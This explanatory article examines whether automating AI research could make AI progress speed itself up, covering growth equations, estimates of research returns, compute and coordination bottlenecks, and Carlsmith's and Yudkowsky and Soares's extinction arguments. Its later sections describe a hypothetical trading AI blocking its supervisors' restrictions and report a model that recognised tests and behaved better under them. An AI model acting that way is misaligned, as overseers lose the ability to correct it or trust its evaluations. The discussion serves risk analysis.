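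METR's team does not seem to have been looking for this result, since thezvi reports that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. Tom Cunningham, the report's first author, also led the September paper in which he and his colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research was growing but still too weak to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

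## When would automated research make AI progress speed itself up?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, which is a single increase in pace. The pace will keep rising on its own only if each software improvement adds more research capacity than is lost as new ideas become harder to find. Economists have a standard equation for this, and putting numbers into it has produced some of the best-known estimates of how fast an intelligence explosion could be.

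### A laboratory that writes papers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers.

Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the laboratory has more researchers each time.

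Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and the third four and a half. Ideas still get harder to find, but two researchers can write three papers in six weeks, and four can write the next four and a half in less than five weeks. The doublings shorten so quickly that, in theory, an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

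### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use a more general version of the same model:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software. If this year's software matches last year's performance with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, and E is the amount of research labour. The Greek letters λ (lambda) and β (beta) are fixed numbers that researchers estimate from past data. Their role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate at which software improves:

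growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The top of the fraction shows how much extra researchers contribute. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The bottom shows how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling the quality of the software halves its growth rate. While people do the research, growth stays steady only if companies keep hiring more of them. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily.

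Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies the researchers. If AI systems come to need half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant. Each software improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, software keeps improving at the same percentage rate. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. The ratio is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles once.

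Ord uses r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the equation for dA/dt once research is fully automated. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but their values can differ. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

The step that makes E proportional to A is most secure when software improvements reduce the compute needed to run AI systems. Many improvements instead produce a more capable system from the same amount of training. Chan and colleagues treat such a gain as if it added researchers in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could understate the gain, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, or overstate it if a more efficient training method yields a system that is only slightly better at research.

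### How quickly the pace could rise

In their main example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They put the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

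A lower value of λ reverses the result. If λ is 0.71, about half of Chan and colleagues' figure, and β is still 1.01, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Time it takes if λ is 1.40 | Time it takes if λ is 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10 months |
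| Ninth | 2 weeks | 2 years |
| All nine together | 17 months | 9 years |

Software ends up 512 times as good in both columns. Progress that slows down can also be fast for a while, if full automation begins with a large jump in pace. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. An r below 1 rules out a lasting acceleration, but people might still have to deal with a year of very fast progress.

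The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly, so the 17-month figure depends on both. If λ and β were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues averaged, say that the data are too poor to determine the two numbers separately, and they hope that the ratio is more reliable. Even a reliable ratio wouldn't be enough to estimate how long the speed-up would take.

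### What the estimates of r rest on

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published their estimates of r through Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). If software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. The value is hard to estimate because nobody has good records of either quantity.

They measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. For software quality, they had only an average growth rate in each field, so they assumed steady progress. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Their 90 percent probability ranges are much wider, at 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The last two ranges include values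 at which progress would fade.

Counting papers also misses ideas that come from neighbouring fields. Modern language models depend on "residual connections", a way of passing information between layers of a network, which owe much to work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, but adding every computer vision paper would bring in a lot of irrelevant research.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled each year. Compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so the combined inputs grew a little more than threefold a year, which puts r just below 1. This measure has the opposite gap, because it omits academic researchers whose ideas OpenAI used.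 Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

The most serious problem is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings relatively small gains when developers train with little compute. A software-driven intelligence explosion, by definition, happens while the supply of chips is fixed, so an estimate that credits all such gains to researchers will make r too high for that case.

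Ho and Whitfill make a rough correction for this. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input and stays fixed, doubling the labour raises the total input by only 26 percent, which cuts r by a factor of three. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, make a smaller correction because they think automated researchers could find ways to learn more from experiments that use less compute.

| Estimate | r while computing power grows | r if computing power is fixed |
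|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, counting papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, using OpenAI's staff and compute | Just below 1 | 0.3 |
| Forethought's best guess | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |

The 17-month example uses the uncorrected figures from the first row, so it assumes that a shortage of compute wouldn't slow the research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this by adding the condition that no other bottlenecks emerge.

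Forethought's range starts from earlier Epoch estimates of r for several kinds of software. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate because these figures leave out some kinds of progress. They thought fine-tuning and better tools, which add to the gains from better training, might double r, and entirely new abilities might double it again. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough that they could change whether the estimate implies progress will speed up or fade.

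The estimates are also less independent than they look. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and both groups relied on work by Epoch. Agreement between the estimates therefore adds little to the evidence from the original data.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much the teams discover. Until someone runs such experiments, the evidence does not settle the sign of λ − β. But values of r above 1 fit the data about as well as values below 1, which makes an acceleration plausible enough to plan for.

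### Millions of automated researchers

The equation describes how the pace changes after full automation, but automation itself could cause an initial jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top human researchers, while leading AI companies now employ thousands.

OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count each run as one researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives their estimate of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

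The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do, which may be wrong at first. Forethought points out that the first systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to produce what a person produces in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. The figure also includes all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, even what it needs to serve customers.

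Extra copies of an AI system may also be worth less than extra people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements very cheaply but mostly stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing results for longer, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that a million copies of the same system might all find the same easy improvements.

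The growth equation gives implausible results for a jump of this size. If research labour rose a thousandfold overnight, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and even a λ of 0.71 would make it 135 times as fast. Nobody expects either, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Economists have tested the equation on research workforces that grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the jump and starting their example at today's pace. Forethought guesses that the jump would shorten the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two months.

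Costs would probably fall after that. Chan and colleagues expect that a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

### How strong the loop is today

All of this describes a laboratory without human researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. If 1 percent more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.5 percent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5.

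In their model, better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities of these three links gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to further improvements of more than 1 percent, and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

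The elasticity of the last link is r. In a fully automated laboratory where E is proportional to A, the first two links have a combined elasticity of 1, so the condition becomes r > 1. The two models therefore give the same condition for full automation, and Cunningham and colleagues' version also covers the period before it.

They put r at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff at leading AI companies and the computing power available for experiments. For the first link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Across past models, ten times as much training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way that more compute does, so one extra point takes roughly 15 percent better algorithms. With r at 1, that improvement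 takes 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

Nobody has measured the middle link directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

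On these figures, the feedback loop is about 60 percent as strong as it would have to be for AI progress to speed itself up. The true figure for this period could be lower, because the staff probably overestimated their gains and research also depends on inputs other than their labour.

But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the fourfold gain came with the last few points, the gain per point may already be closer to 15 percent for the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

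By October 2026, Anthropic's staff had doubled their estimate within a few months, to twelvefold. At the threshold of 15 percent per point, productivity doubles after five points. If Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year, as METR's data suggest, they gain five points in about two months. Productivity would have to double in that time to reach the threshold, and a doubling in four months would fall well short. We can't tell from informal polls whether the doubling took closer to two months or four.

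The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve and use threefold a year. Another, by Ho, is tenfold a year when it includes every stage of development. In the same formula, that would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate would exceed. A third estimate, 2.5-fold a year for the main stage of training at the largest scale, would raise the threshold to about 18 percent. Whether the loop is still too weak therefore depends on which published estimate one uses.

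OpenAI's use of its own models adds to the doubt. The company reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not keeping up, r has fallen and the threshold is higher. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the economic loop, in which better models help pay for more chips.

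Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce a burst of growth that ends when the other parts limit overall progress. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, if a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed.

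They also think acceleration is more likely to begin with tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI systems could then keep getting better at improving their own training code while improving much more slowly at work whose results are harder to judge.

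## What could slow or stop the acceleration?

Even if AI progress speeds itself up, it could still run short of something that AI systems can't supply. The obvious candidate is computing power, because the number of chips stays roughly the same in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

### Computing power for experiments

Automating research would multiply the ideas for better training methods but not the chips needed to test them. Progress could continue if more thinking reduced the need for experiments, for instance by helping researchers choose the most informative ones or learn the same thing from smaller ones.

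Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They estimated how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024, and used this to calculate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per employee, σ is 2.

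If σ is above 1, a large enough workforce can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling no matter how many automated researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed team of people would also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

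They got opposite results depending on what they counted. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and at −0.10 when they counted how many experiments near the scale of the largest models a company could run. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace such experiments at all.

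The answers differ because the largest models kept growing. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as if they were replacing staff with chips. But each near-frontier experiment needed so much more compute that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if more staff couldn't make up for fewer experiments.

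Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and their headcounts mix researchers with other staff. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, just across the threshold. The lower estimate has a worse problem because, for lack of better data, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They accept that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

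The dispute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve the predictions. But if σ is below 1, a one-time improvement would raise the ceiling without removing it, even if researchers could learn from experiments a thousandth of the size and so run a thousand times as many. To avoid a ceiling, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

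### Training data and answers that are hard to check

AI systems also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues expect that from about 2028 new internet data won't appear fast enough to sustain even today's pace. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by having models learn from their own successful attempts, but that requires a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded.

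*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. It found that training a system on its own output works better where something can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, than it does elsewhere. Systems that grade their own work can learn to exploit the grader. In one study it describes, language models that revised literary translations improved the style much more than the accuracy. The survey covers only published work, so companies may have better unpublished methods.

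Much of AI research is easy to check, so AI might keep speeding it up even if good data were scarce, but the shortage might limit what the resulting systems can do. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration. AI systems might write excellent training code and still be mediocre at biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues think society would have more time to respond if AI became good at AI research before fields like biology.

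### Tasks left to people

People still choose most of the research questions at AI companies. Suppose AI systems can do a share α (alpha) of all research tasks and people do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a proof that, even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here L is the capacity of the human staff working alone, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The formula applies when σ is between 0 and 1.

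| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum capacity if σ is close to 0 | Maximum capacity if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times the human staff's | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If σ is close to 0, every task is essential. When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the whole staff can move to the remaining 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. Research then speeds up at most tenfold, however good the AI systems are at the other tasks.

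The limit rises steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks, which is why Davidson and colleagues could show that fast enough automation can in principle overcome its bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation longest or how much those tasks will slow research. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The 26 percent of tasks that Claude led in August is a measure of only the first.

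### Work that has to happen in order

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that even if AI systems can do every task, progress could be slower than the usual models predict, because some steps in research have to happen one after another. Adding engineers to a robot factory, however many, won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. The growth equation that Chan and colleagues use has no such limit, so it allows progress to be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

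Experiments cause some of the delay because a training run is a long series of calculations, many of which need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but each run still takes time. Coordination is also a constraint, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a small test of this with automated laboratories that write research papers. One laboratory alone wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2 percent accuracy on its task. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8 percent. The three reached each level of accuracy sooner, but tripling the number of papers raised the final score by only 1.6 percentage points. The gain may have been small partly because the score was getting harder to raise, and a better experiment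 would have to separate that effect from duplicated work.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and results. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and recombining work improve. If the tools keep up with the growing number of researchers, the usual models hold. If they fall behind the number of researchers but still improve faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

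Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that nobody can predict its timing from r alone. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping.

### How long each round takes

Training runs can currently take three months or more, and an improved system can't start work on its successor until it has been trained. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can head towards infinity or is merely very fast.

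The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain speeds up research immediately. Ord instead models improvement as a series of rounds. He proves that capability reaches infinity by some date only if the total length of infinitely many rounds is finite and their total gain is infinite.

The first condition is much harder to meet. If every round takes at least a day, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. Suppose each round takes six months and squares a system's capability score. A score of 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within two years. That is much faster than exponential growth, but the score never becomes infinite. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, however, the score becomes infinite in a finite time even if each round adds only one point.

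Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computers become infinitely fast after four years.

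Now add a floor, so that no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips.

| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a six-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 16 times |
| 5 years | | 64 times |
| 10 years | | 65,536 times |

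For three and a half years the floor makes no difference. After that, speed quadruples every year, which is ordinary exponential growth, although much faster than at the start. Someone who measured speed only during those three and a half years couldn't have told which column applied. Ord argues that measurements of AI progress over a limited period likewise can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later.

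He thinks that a real intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, progress is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off.

The minimum length of a round depends on what is being improved. Ord puts it at decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better method of initial training, and seconds for an AI system that rewrites the software tools around it. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the whole, so he doubts they could sustain an explosion by themselves. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around long training runs, such as improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, but say nobody knows how much improvement these can produce.

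Nobody knows where progress would level off either. It could stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself, at the best performance that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. Ord notes that people often assume an intelligence explosion would continue to those ultimate limits.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Some critics think obstacles like these are reason enough to give the idea little credence. Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed philosophical case for this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, with an argument that has four premises.

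1. The singularity hypothesis requires the general intelligence of AI systems to grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
2. Growth like that would be extraordinary, so believing in it requires very strong evidence.
3. There are specific reasons to expect the growth to slow down.
4. The leading arguments for the hypothesis don't overcome those reasons.

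The first premise sets a high bar, but Thorstad takes it from the hypothesis's supporters. Chalmers, for example, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad supports the second premise by pointing out that fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

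Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

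He is right about that, but chips kept improving throughout those years because the industry kept increasing its research effort. The growth models include both the increasing difficulty and the increasing effort, and in them diminishing returns don't necessarily stop an explosion. It is uncertain whether effort would outpace difficulty, because the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has raised ratings only linearly. Ord's paper contains a partial reply: chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Measured by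 those odds, the same progress is exponential.

The later models mostly avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently AI systems use computing power, which determines how many AI researchers the same chips can run. Ord observes that they therefore model a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's objection still applies to anyone who infers from a thousandfold gain in efficiency that AI will far surpass human thought.

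Thorstad examines Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for the fourth premise. Chalmers argues that small differences in the ability to design things can produce large differences in what gets designed. He points out that Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did.

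In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models how fast a system improves as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. Intelligence explodes if effort is high and recalcitrance stays low. In one version of his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom suggests, for example, that the first computer emulation of a human brain might be easy to improve. Thorstad agrees that it might be at first, but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns to set in.

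Thorstad's criticisms of both arguments are convincing, because neither argument establishes that rapid improvement would last. Estimates of r are closer to the kind of evidence he asks for, but they are too uncertain to support such a large claim. Some of the physical limits he cites, such as transistors approaching the size of atoms, matter less for an explosion that doesn't need better chips. His point about bottlenecks is the hardest to answer, because no later model shows that experiments, human tasks or training time won't hold progress back.

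### How large an acceleration would be dangerous?

Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues across many orders of magnitude, but the argument for catastrophe may need much less growth. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress and many of the same dangers. Even the population growth that Thorstad describes, which did not become infinite, would amount to a sevenfold increase between 1900 and 2100.

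Several of the obstacles would still allow an acceleration of roughly this size. If AI did 90 percent of research tasks and every task were essential, research capacity could still rise almost tenfold. With a λ of 0.71, the lower value in the earlier growth example, that would make progress about five times as fast, as long as researchers could run enough experiments. A minimum generation time might not matter until after years' worth of progress had happened. A shortage of computing power is more likely to prevent the burst altogether, because it could hold back automated researchers from the start.

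According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters in a pilot study estimated the chance of a smaller speed-up, with the progress of 2018 to 2024 compressed into two years. They put it at 18 percent in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

How much acceleration is too much depends on how long people need to understand a new system and fix its problems. If that takes six months at today's pace of progress, the newest systems will be half a year ahead of the one they studied by the time they finish. If progress were ten times faster, the gap would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

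## How could faster AI research lead to extinction or permanent loss of control?

The years-long lag between safety research and the newest AI systems matters only if those systems might do something dangerous. The argument that they might doesn't depend on automating AI research. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most careful versions of this argument, and it relies less on very rapid progress than some others do. But a fast acceleration would make several steps in the argument more likely.

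### Why a capable system might seek power

An AI system that plans towards a goal will usually get further with more money, more computing power and fewer people able to switch it off. This is true of almost any goal, so a system could seek power even though nobody gave it a desire for power. Suppose a company sets a system to earn as much as possible from trading, and the system learns that its supervisors plan to restrict it. Blocking the restriction would raise its earnings, so it may do that unless its training has made it put the supervisors' wishes first. Such a system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

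Carlsmith thinks this makes AI different from other dangerous technologies. Radioactive contamination, for example, spreads and is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can work out how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

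| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
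| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. Carlsmith doubts the third partly because ordinary testing should expose many dangerous tendencies unless a system hides them, and only some systems would have reason to. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of ending human control.

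In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Someone who thinks companies are now certain to build such systems would set the first two premises to 100 percent, which roughly doubles the original estimate to about 10 percent even if the other premises stay the same.

### Do long chains of premises mislead?

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who never gives any premise more than a 90 percent chance can give at most 53 percent to a conclusion that requires six premises, and at most 35 percent to one that requires ten. It is also hard to imagine fully what the earlier premises would imply for the later ones. For example, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety methods are probably poor, and the later estimates should reflect that. Carlsmith treats his figure as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen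 even if one of the premises is false.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the report for focusing on how people might avoid catastrophe instead of how they could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The researcher Nate Soares has a similar worry. The choice of question can change whether safety looks likely or unlikely. For example, if safety requires five things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones do, the chance that all five go right is only 33 percent.

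A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's draft, objected that an estimate of 5 percent means being 95 percent confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Carlsmith replied that assessing a claim without breaking it into parts is also risky, because this can hide how many things must all be true for the claim to hold.

He also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 percent, but this isn't an independent check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. When he put low and high values into the six-premise version, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. That range summarizes what the argument supports better than any single figure does.

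### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. They use "superintelligence" to mean a system better than humanity at almost every mental task.

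Their first reason is that developers don't write goals into an AI system. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy. An AI system that behaved well in training might likewise pursue something nobody foresaw once it had more options.

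They also argue that very few possible goals would be best served by keeping people alive, since people use resources and might build a rival superintelligence. Finally, developers would get no second attempt. They can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and a method that works on those may fail on the first system capable of it.

This last point is the most open to dispute. If abilities rise gradually, developers can learn a lot about a system just above the dangerous level from one just below it. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures to come first, and he warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable". A reader can accept that developers have poor control over a system's goals and still doubt that their mistakes would be fatal nearly every time. But this argument is weaker if progress accelerates, because each new system would differ much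 more from the last.

### What acceleration adds

Suppose a company releases a new model every three months. If progress were ten times faster, each release would bring as much progress as 30 months does today. Ord warns that such jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

Safety research might speed up too, but Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that it would fall behind because its success is harder to measure. A system that recognises it is being tested can fake good behaviour, though it can't fake problem-solving ability it lacks. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of such recognition in 29 percent of test transcripts, though the model's output mentioned it in only about 1 percent. Suppressing these internal signs made misbehaviour modestly more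 common, so the tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

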